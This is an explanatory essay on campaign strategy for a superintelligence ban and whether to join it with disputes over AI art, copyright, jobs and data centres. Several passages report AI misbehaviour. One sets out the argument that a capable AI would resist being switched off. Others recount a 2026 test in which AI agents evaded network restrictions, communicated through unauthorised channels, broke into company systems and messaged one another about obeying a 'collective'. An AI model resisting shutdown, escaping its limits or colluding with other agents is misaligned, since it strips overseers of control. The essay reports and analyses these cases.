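# Whether a campaign against superintelligence should be kept separate from disputes over AI art, copyright and other AI issues

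## The demand to stop superintelligence and the other disputes about AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaign groups and politicians have asked governments to prevent its development, or at least to delay it until people know how to control it. The phrase "superintelligence ban" covers every version of that demand, whether through a treaty, a statute or an open-ended pause. Over the same years illustrators, musicians, parents, workers and people living near data centres have come into conflict with the AI industry for other reasons. Campaigners for a ban disagree about how far to take up those causes.

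Legislators need a more exact definition, and theirs can differ considerably from the usual one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because matching humans is enough, the bill would cover systems well short of the usual "far exceeds the best humans". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

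### Why some researchers fear losing control

The catastrophic risk that matters most to these campaigners is that advanced AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The argument for taking this risk seriously starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until a system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a situation that training did not cover. A system whose aims differ slightly from its developers' intentions is only a nuisance as long as people can correct it or switch it off. But almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system stays on, so a system that plans well has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also better than people at persuasion and computer security, it might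 succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, concludes in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Others who share the worry are less certain of the outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PauseAI (2026), a protest group, that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. These figures are judgements, with no past superintelligences to check them against. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with the prominent worriers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has dismissed the danger as overblown for years.

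People who worry about superintelligence now have a more concrete example to cite. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got round network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The incident is evidence that capable systems can evade their developers' limits. It is much weaker evidence of an extinction risk, since the agents were not superintelligent and people regained control.

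### The campaign groups

MIRI has the most detailed proposal. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its governance team drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the treaty in full. The United States and China would sign first. They would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would monitor runs above 10^22. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the proposed maximum. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility, and governments would restrict research into stronger or cheaper training methods for general-purpose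 systems. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications would stay legal. None of the treaty's fifteen articles deals with copyright or jobs.

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and works mainly by lobbying. By its own count, it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians since November 2024. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed its campaign by July 2026. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so the lawmakers who back it do not necessarily support a ban. The ban is in a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose in September 2026. The bill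 lacks government backing, and such bills rarely become law (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

PauseAI is a network of volunteers in more than 15 countries. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started it in 2023. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two of its current organisers, da Rui and Fournes, describes its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, makes much the same demand, but the two groups have fallen out publicly over conduct. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the international group objected to attacks on people's character.

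Two research and advocacy organisations are better known for open letters. The Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. In 2025 it organised the Superintelligence Statement, which called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement proposed no particular law, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

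Stop AI, a smaller group, broke away from PauseAI because its leaders would not allow illegal protest, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Some allies agree on little beyond the need for restraint. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, both called for tight restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to Chinese access to American AI, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts.

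### The dispute over art and copyright

Generative AI systems, which produce text, pictures, music or video on request, learn from human work. Developers collect a huge number of examples, often by scraping (automatically copying) them from websites. During training, the model predicts missing parts of these examples, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the originals. The finished model does not normally store a library of the originals, though it can sometimes reproduce one closely. Much of the training material is under copyright, and developers have mostly used it without asking the owners.

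Artists who object want developers to ask for consent and pay. Some would settle for a working way to opt out, and some also want platforms to label AI-made work so buyers can tell. An American advertising campaign launched in January 2026 under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation" brought these demands together. According to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign*, more than 700 people had signed at the launch, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and the members of R.E.M., and the organisers presented licensing and opt-outs as the practical remedy.

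The organiser was the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition with more than 180 members. Its members include artists' associations as well as the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies for record companies. Critics object to this mixture. Hogg and Garcia (2026) argue in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* that the big rights-holders in the coalition have long pushed for enforcement that serves labels and publishers first.

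Hogg and Garcia's main objection is that the word "theft" treats as one act three that the law treats differently. Scraping raises questions about consent and access to data. Training raises the question of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The tests for fair use include whether the use transforms the work and whether it takes over the work's market. Outputs raise the question of how often a model reproduces protected material and what would stop it. American courts have begun to rule on these points one at a time. Hogg and Garcia also doubt that compulsory licensing would help the people it is meant for, because most working illustrators and small labels, unlike large catalogue owners and technology firms, cannot afford to negotiate.

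Supporters of the campaign think this gets the illustrator's position backwards. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* argues that if training needs no licence, independent artists have no control over the use of their work and nothing to bring to a negotiation. It adds that collective schemes for licensing large numbers of small works already exist and could extend to AI if developers accepted the principle of paying. The disagreement is partly about the law and partly about who would collect the money. Neither part depends on superintelligence, since illustrators could lose income to AI even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

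### Other contested matters, and why opinions do not line up

Lost income for artists is one of the present harms, meaning damage that people attribute to AI already in use. Several other disputes concern present harms or fears about the near future:

- Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision, and opponents want people to keep that decision.
- Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or voices of real people, and fraudsters and harassers use them against private citizens as well as celebrities.
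- In schools, parents and teachers disagree about whether AI tools help pupils learn or spare them the effort of thinking.
- Workers fear that employers will replace them with AI, and economists and investors disagree about how many jobs will go.
- Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, draw opposition from people who object to their use of electricity, water and land.

Some researchers who work on AI's present harms see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from those harms. Texas Public Radio calls them the AI ethics camp and names the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as a leading voice. It is just as common for people to oppose superintelligence without opposing AI in general. PauseAI, in its published answers to sceptics, describes most of its members as techno-optimists, and one of its supporters objected when Transformer used the label "anti-AI".

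Individual protesters show that a person's opinion of AI art tells a campaigner rather little about their opinion of superintelligence. Outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told a reporter that only a treaty could save the world from annihilation. Yet Davis also praised the current technology as very clever and held a placard made with the help of AI, which showed humanoid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini walking away from a race, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. After a march in London nine months earlier, sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speeches were full of "AI hype" and that warnings about superhuman machines made the worst possible basis for a popular front. An illustrator who would never use an image generator can hold the same view.

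### Four ways to arrange a campaign

A single-demand campaign asks for one thing and takes no position on other issues. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends this approach, under which supporters may hold any view on AI art, drone warfare or AI in schools and may campaign on those issues elsewhere.

In joint action, groups march or lobby together but keep their own demands and names, as they did at the London march of 28 February 2026. PauseAI's British branch organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that is concerned with harms from current AI products and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, one PauseAI organiser spoke about autonomous weapons, marchers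 talked about data centres and water, and a picturebook maker carried a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". PauseAI asked for a pause throughout, and no one had to endorse another group's programme.

PauseAI (2024) once came close to offering a package, meaning a list of demands on several issues that supporters must endorse as a whole. Its October proposal called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under further measures, it also listed a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, partly to help with copyright and partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. Someone who wanted the halt but thought training on copyrighted material was fair use would have had to accept the ban or ignore it.

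The last arrangement, one demand with many reasons, is easy to confuse with a package because the crowds look alike. On 11 July 2026, about 400 people marched in San Francisco behind a group called Stop the AI Race. Its only demand was that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing if all the others credibly did so. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported that the marchers cited job cuts, rising rents, environmental damage and extinction, and that one sign read "Stop slop", a reference to low-quality AI-made content. The group welcomed people who marched because of rents without making any demand about rents.

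These arrangements differ partly because "separate" can refer to demands, messages or organisations, and a campaign can keep one of these separate while mixing the others. PauseAI Australia has a mixed membership. One of its founding directors, commenting beneath *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. Its volunteers nevertheless keep their message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and return to it when somebody brings up data centres. Maxime Fournes, who leads the international PauseAI, insists with da Rui that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and is wary of groups that build on general hostility to AI. Yet outside Google DeepMind's London office in February, Fournes told a crowd worried about labour, art and democracy as well as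 safety that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded AI should slow down.

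## The case for a separate campaign

Some people wanted campaigners against superintelligence to take a strong stand against AI art or robotic weapons, arguing that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't take a side on AI art, but argue that the simpler message would lose the superintelligence ban too many supporters.

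### From shared survival to a single demand

The argument for a separate campaign starts from the premise that a rogue superintelligence would kill people who love self-driving cars along with people who hate them. Both groups therefore have a common interest in preventing it, whatever else they disagree about.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban can't succeed with the support of only those people who agree on everything, because too many countries must coordinate and too many factions within them are at odds. Either the United States or China could defeat MIRI's draft treaty by staying out. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. By contrast, one country can pass a copyright law alone and still help its own artists.

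The remaining premise is that each added condition drives somebody away. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence and enjoys image generators can join a campaign that takes no position on them, but not one that requires members to condemn them. One participant in February's London march, writing in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), expects everyone to die if companies build superintelligence but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress". However, an added demand might also bring people in, and the premise doesn't account for them.

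Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that campaigners should not bundle any other issue with the survival of humanity. They cite the Cold War, when East and West cooperated to prevent nuclear war while each still considered the other a terrible threat.

*Keep the Coalition Large* urges people to keep working on other AI issues. Yudkowsky and Soares think a campaign would also fall apart if it refused allies because of their opinions on AI art. An illustrator who wants to outlaw image generators is as welcome as someone who uses them daily, provided that neither makes the other's agreement a condition of working together.

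### Explaining a danger that people have not seen

Even if extra issues drove nobody away, they might make the danger harder to understand. To see why anyone would want a ban, a listener has to take in several unfamiliar ideas at once. AI systems keep getting more capable, and the leading companies are trying to build systems that outdo every human, partly by having AI do the research that produces better AI. Nobody has a reliable way to control what such systems would pursue. Any company or country that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. People who hear all this tend to picture a better version of today's chatbot. A speech that moves from extinction to deepfakes and water use encourages that mistake, because deepfakes and water use are problems of today's products.

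The mistake matters because a ban would be drastic. The limits on computing in MIRI's treaty look absurd as a response to a better chatbot. If milder policies were enough, a campaign could perhaps win them with supporters who understood them only vaguely. Soares similarly argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that deepfakes and AI-assisted bioterrorism call for different solutions from superintelligence, and that the world is very unlikely to respond adequately without discussing the actual problem.

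Alliances that rest on a shared word carry a related risk. *Conflationary Alliances*, an essay that circulated on LessWrong, describes groups that stay together because their members never settle what their central term means, and suggests that big-tent politics tends to produce them. "AI safety" could easily become such a term. A parent may use it to mean chatbots that do not harm teenagers, while a MIRI researcher means systems that people can still switch off. Together they might win an "AI safety" law that does nothing about superintelligence.

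This comprehension argument rests on experience of conversations, which doesn't show how much harm a passing mention of deepfakes does. The argument also doesn't apply to present incidents that involve a loss of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office based much of its case for the bill on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and quoted messages the agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". People who have heard about that incident can probably imagine a system that resists its owners more easily than people who have heard only the word "extinction".

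### Whether the audience believes the campaigner

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wants AI to develop faster and opposes a ban. Yet in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction. He is contemptuous of organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He describes a British group's tests of alarming messages, in which extinction did badly and warfare, the environment, job loss and harm to children did better. He predicts a lot of campaigning on the themes that did better. When critics of AI make an argument, Ng considers its merits but also asks whether they hold a consistent position or are promoting whatever works at the moment.

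Some advocates openly choose their themes this way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend campaigning on everyday concerns such as jobs and children, partly because existential risk came last in their message test. They hope such campaigns will create demand for measures against AI risk as a whole.

Soares thinks the approach fails even as a tactic, because a campaigner who privately considers data-centre water use minor will argue about it badly, and listeners will notice that something is off. He recalls dinners in Washington at which guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, presumably as the more respectable worry, and an elected official replied that he was far more afraid of self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and might be only three years away. This is an advocate's anecdote, but it suggests that some campaigners underestimate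 what politicians are willing to hear.

Ng's complaint is about insincerity, though, and a campaign whose members fear both extinction and the ruin of illustrators can sincerely talk about both. Ng's respect also has not turned into support. In the same letter, Ng celebrates the failure of the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and backs a White House proposal to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development.

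A broad campaign could still lose credibility even if all its members are sincere. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Leicht expects that any mass movement would have to recruit people through their fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain and to make progress on, so they would gradually take over the movement. Politicians might also stop believing that the movement was genuine. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht puts down to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. If organisers had visibly drummed up that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it.

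Leicht would prefer a mixture of narrow organisations, perhaps one for workers and another for artists worried about copyright. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. But Leicht also argues that AI changes so fast that a popular movement will get stuck on outdated demands, as it would have if it had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4. That counts against a mass campaign for a ban too. A general demand to prohibit superintelligence should stay relevant for longer, but any law or treaty that enacts it will need technical thresholds, and those will go out of date.

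### Stop the AI Race

Another reason to keep the demand narrow is to reach staff at the AI companies. They could slow AI development sooner than most people, and they are unlikely to listen to a campaign that calls their whole trade theft. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, planned the Stop the AI Race march of 21 March 2026 in San Francisco with this in mind. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible", Trazzi said in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The organisers wanted something that company leaders and employees could support, and they especially hoped to reach Anthropic employees who had joined believing that the company would develop AI responsibly.

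Trazzi had tried this before, in a September 2025 hunger strike with Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind's London office. For about two and a half weeks, they asked the company to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. They ended the strike for health reasons without an agreement. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so". Trazzi considers the hunger strike a success and the support of Google employees crucial to it.

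The March demand was similar. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise publicly to pause if every other lab did. A chief executive who made that promise would give up nothing until rivals had promised too, and an engineer could support it without asking an employer to lose the race. The companies had also partly conceded the point already. The organisers' event page cited Hassabis's remark, a comment by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, and OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another lab gets closer to artificial general intelligence. The demand did not specify how a pause would work, and Understanding AI suggests that this vagueness helped to attract a larger group. It was not a demand for a superintelligence ban, since it asked only for a promise from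 companies and did not call for government action.

The organisers' page recorded 189 attendees at the march. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens". Understanding AI counted about 200, compared with roughly 25 at earlier American AI safety protests. A speaker at the march recalls in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most marchers thought AI quite likely to kill everyone, and that nearly all had come because they knew someone else who was going. Such people had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's protests, so the march reached new supporters. The speaker guesses that timing and branding both helped.

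The crowd was still small. The joint London march three weeks earlier had been larger, and hundreds of people had come to one planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concludes that hedged demands about what chief executives should do if others do the same "can only rally so many people". Trazzi might accept that, since he chose access over numbers, so the companies' response is a better test than the size of the crowd.

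Financial Express reported that by July no company had directly answered the demand. Anthropic had come closest. According to Philstar (2026), it said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause, but that companies in multiple countries would have to stop together under rules they could verify. It added that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers verifiably did the same. Trazzi does not consider this expectation a commitment.

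Then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. All this makes it plausible that insiders will accept a narrow enough request. There is no evidence that the march influenced them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects the alarm at OpenAI with rapid gains in capability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

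Another difficulty is that insiders may accept a request because they give up so little by doing so. After the employees' statement, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the company leaders who had signed it that "they could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The same criticism can be made of the conditional pause, because every company can agree to it and then keep going while it waits for the others to stop.

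Trazzi's group soon moved away from the access strategy. In July it kept its single demand but brought together 13 groups, and Trazzi led chants of expletives against Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. On 17 September marchers asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, which asks much more of an engineer than supporting a conditional promise. Dozens of people attended, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In October one of the group's organisers spoke at a rally for a general freeze on AI, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

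### Speaking about other issues without packaging them

Campaigners can refuse to bundle issues and still talk about them, because having an opinion about AI art doesn't make agreement on it a condition for working together. Soares grants that campaigners might gain support by pointing out where superintelligence and other issues overlap.

How much restraint a campaigner needs depends on the reason for separation. Keeping the coalition large only requires setting no extra conditions for joining. Credibility requires people to say what they believe, no matter how many subjects that covers. Helping people understand the issue requires more restraint, at least in a short meeting with a legislator, where discussing chatbots in schools leaves less time to explain loss of control. Access probably requires the most restraint, because engineers may refuse to talk to a group that publicly calls their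 products theft, even if the group makes no demand about it. An organisation also has less freedom to comment on other issues than its members do, because outsiders will tend to read its official statements as terms of membership.

Sanders talks about many AI issues together but puts his demands in separate bills. In March 2026, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, and he warned in a single sentence about the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and human survival. His September bill with Casar deals only with superintelligence and advanced AI. A senator who likes data centres could vote for the second bill and against the first, although one who dislikes Sanders's economics may distrust both.

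### Is the ban less divisive than what it leaves out?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival as something people agree on and AI art as something they disagree about. American polls support them on survival, but it is much less clear that other AI issues are more divisive. In October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities in both parties supported both priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The parties differed more over environmental harm, which mattered to more Democrats, and over economic growth and competition with China, which mattered to more Republicans.

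Copyright does not obviously divide voters either. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a survey in which protecting copyright was among the most bipartisan issues in the country. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned the survey and had an interest in that result. People who want to protect copyright can also disagree about whether AI training infringes it, and their answers are little guide to whether they object to AI art.

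The ban is popular when pollsters describe it in general terms. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the Sanders and Casar bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The question combined a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so the result does not measure support for the ban alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

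Voters agree less about what a ban would require. A ban would achieve little if other countries ignored it, but Fox News (2026) reported that voters split 51 to 49 in May on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Respondents might answer differently about superintelligence in particular. President Trump already opposes slowing down for fear that China will gain an advantage.

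Politicians have been warier of a pause on AI than of a pause on data centres, one of the causes that a separate campaign would leave out. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential contenders avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposal, while midterm candidates from both parties more readily embraced a data-centre pause. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

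The argument for separation holds even if other demands are less divisive than the ban, as these findings suggest. Adding a demand, however popular, cannot increase the number of people who accept everything on the list, and it reduces that number if some people would accept the ban but reject the addition. But leaving out other AI issues is unlikely to keep the campaign out of party politics, because the ban itself raises the dispute over China.

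### People who doubt the danger

*Keep the Coalition Large* asks whether humanity should go extinct and give way to something bleak, and invites everyone who answers "no" to cooperate. Almost everyone would answer "no". But someone who considers superintelligence impossible, distant or easy to control, as Ng does, also wants to survive and has no reason to ban it. An appeal to shared survival works only on people who believe, or can be persuaded, that superintelligence threatens it.

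In April 2025, more than four in ten Americans did not express worry that AI would threaten the future of humanity. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56 percent did, including 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. These shares may have changed since, as the poll came well before the incidents of 2026.

Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still want precautions, much as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on roughly these terms. He was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction but admitted that this might be a failure of imagination, and he thought the book's proposals deserved "serious consideration", which is much weaker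 than support for a ban. A treaty restricting chips and research across the world would also be far more expensive than fire insurance, and people who expect great benefits from AI will see the delay as a serious loss.

Doubters may also support a narrow demand for reasons that have little to do with survival. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the July march for asking for something specific that companies could conceivably grant, and would not have joined a protest organised around "AI BAD". Even if the danger is smaller than the gloomiest marchers imagine, Sloan wants a pause as proof that people can still make choices about powerful technology instead of leaving them to the market. Sloan could march for that reason because the demand was not tied to a particular justification.

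## The case for campaigning together

PauseAI US deliberately recruits people like Sloan. Its leader, Holly Elmore, describes it as an alliance of everyone who wants companies to stop training frontier systems (the most capable ones) "for whatever reason they may have". Its members include artists who fear for their jobs and object to AI companies using their copyrighted work. Actors from the union SAG-AFTRA have joined because they want to keep control of their digital likenesses, and other members come from climate activism, diplomacy and campaigns against deepfakes. Elmore, like most leaders of the PauseAI groups, fears extinction most. She also worries that AI systems may be sentient, and thinks a pause would be safest for them too.

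Elmore argues that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction can work together, because the case for a pause doesn't depend on which of them is right. In her view, when nobody understands a powerful technology, the sensible next step is to stop making it more powerful, whatever outcome one fears most. She calls the quarrel between the two groups a "silly feud", since a pause would help with both concerns.

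PauseAI US makes no demand about copyright or likenesses, so people can support its one demand, a pause, for different reasons. An artist and someone who loves image generators can both join if they want a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would have little reason to object to that. They differ from Elmore mostly over whether a campaign should seek supporters with other grievances, and how much it should say about those grievances once those supporters join.

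The benefit to artists is less clear. A pause would stop companies from training stronger models, but today's image generators would stay on the market and keep competing with illustrators. A pause would therefore give people who fear superintelligence most of what they want, while protecting illustrators mainly from generators that don't exist yet.

### A common opponent

Other advocates of joint campaigning base their argument on the companies' conduct. The firms racing to build superintelligence also copied illustrators' work without asking, released the chatbots that parents worry about and created the demand for new data centres. They make these decisions with little outside oversight, and other people bear much of the risk. If unaccountable power is the underlying problem, the companies' opponents don't need to agree on how capable AI is. People who think AI systems merely string plausible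 words together want to keep them out of hospitals and hiring decisions, while people who think the systems may soon outwit everyone want development to stop before that happens. Both groups would gain from closer government scrutiny, slower research and less hype, and neither has much influence alone.

Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion who helped set up Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the safety and ethics camps both had good points and needed to come together to make an impact. A progressive writer in Common Dreams, who used to think otherwise, now calls AI "an accelerant" of older struggles because it gives states better surveillance and companies new power over workers. The writer adds that the race to build systems more capable than people could create "risks that make every other victory impossible to sustain". This argument gives trade unionists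 a reason to care about superintelligence as well as wages.

Bernie Sanders links the issues by repeating a question in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published by his Senate office. He asks how the country can "rush forward" when AI is undermining democracy, and asks the same question about electricity bills and scarce water. Listeners with different concerns can all end up wanting AI to slow down.

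However, people with a common opponent may want different things done about it. Someone who mainly objects to corporate power might be satisfied if the government broke up OpenAI or nationalised it, but a smaller or public laboratory could still build superintelligence. A novelist who wants payment for training data might be satisfied with a licence fee. The argument is therefore strongest when the coalition asks the companies to slow down, and weaker when it asks for anything more specific.

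The allies also disagree about facts. Understanding AI points out that some opponents of AI dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at the Howell Township data-centre meeting mentioned water, a problem that some AI safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI agrees with those advocates. The allies can march together without settling such questions, but they would find it harder to write a joint leaflet.

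### Which messages move people

Campaigning together could also attract more supporters. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If jobs and children motivate people more than extinction does, allies who talk about those concerns might bring the mass support that campaigners against superintelligence lack.

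Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested this in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, the lab had said it would randomly divide a representative sample into groups and present each group with different harms from AI. It would then measure what people said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

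In the trial, participants read about a harm, and the researchers turned participants' willingness to act into an index. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Job loss scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index ranks harms against one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that a march about the environment would draw seven times as many people as one about extinction.

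How much an AI issue worried people was a poor guide to how willing they were to act on it. Social Change Lab also found that environmental harm made people most willing to act, although autonomous weapons concerned them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) inferred from that concern that weapons were the issue most likely to set off protest. Job loss, which people often name first when pollsters ask what worries them about AI, scored little more than half as high as environmental harm on willingness to act.

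Trippenbach and colleagues used a different method in a US survey of 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked which messages would make respondents most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly picked messages, and so saw each message about three times on average.

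Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Jobs could still be hard to build a movement on, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but seldom connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

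Both trials are decent evidence that extinction was a poor recruiting message at the time, but much weaker evidence for a coalition, because they compared messages rather than demands. The British petition asked for AI regulation, which an illustrator can want without wanting a superintelligence ban. An American who picked a message about jobs may have had wage insurance in mind. Neither trial tested the mix of messages that people hear at a joint march, where one speaker talks about extinction and the next about children. The American method also forces respondents to rank messages, so a message can finish last and still persuade some people. Social Change Lab's own proposal lists the possibility that messages that work in an experiment will not mobilise anyone outside it.

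Both trials also predate the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, and partly because nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which did affect public opinion on nuclear war. They think it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about loss of control should have become more persuasive once OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

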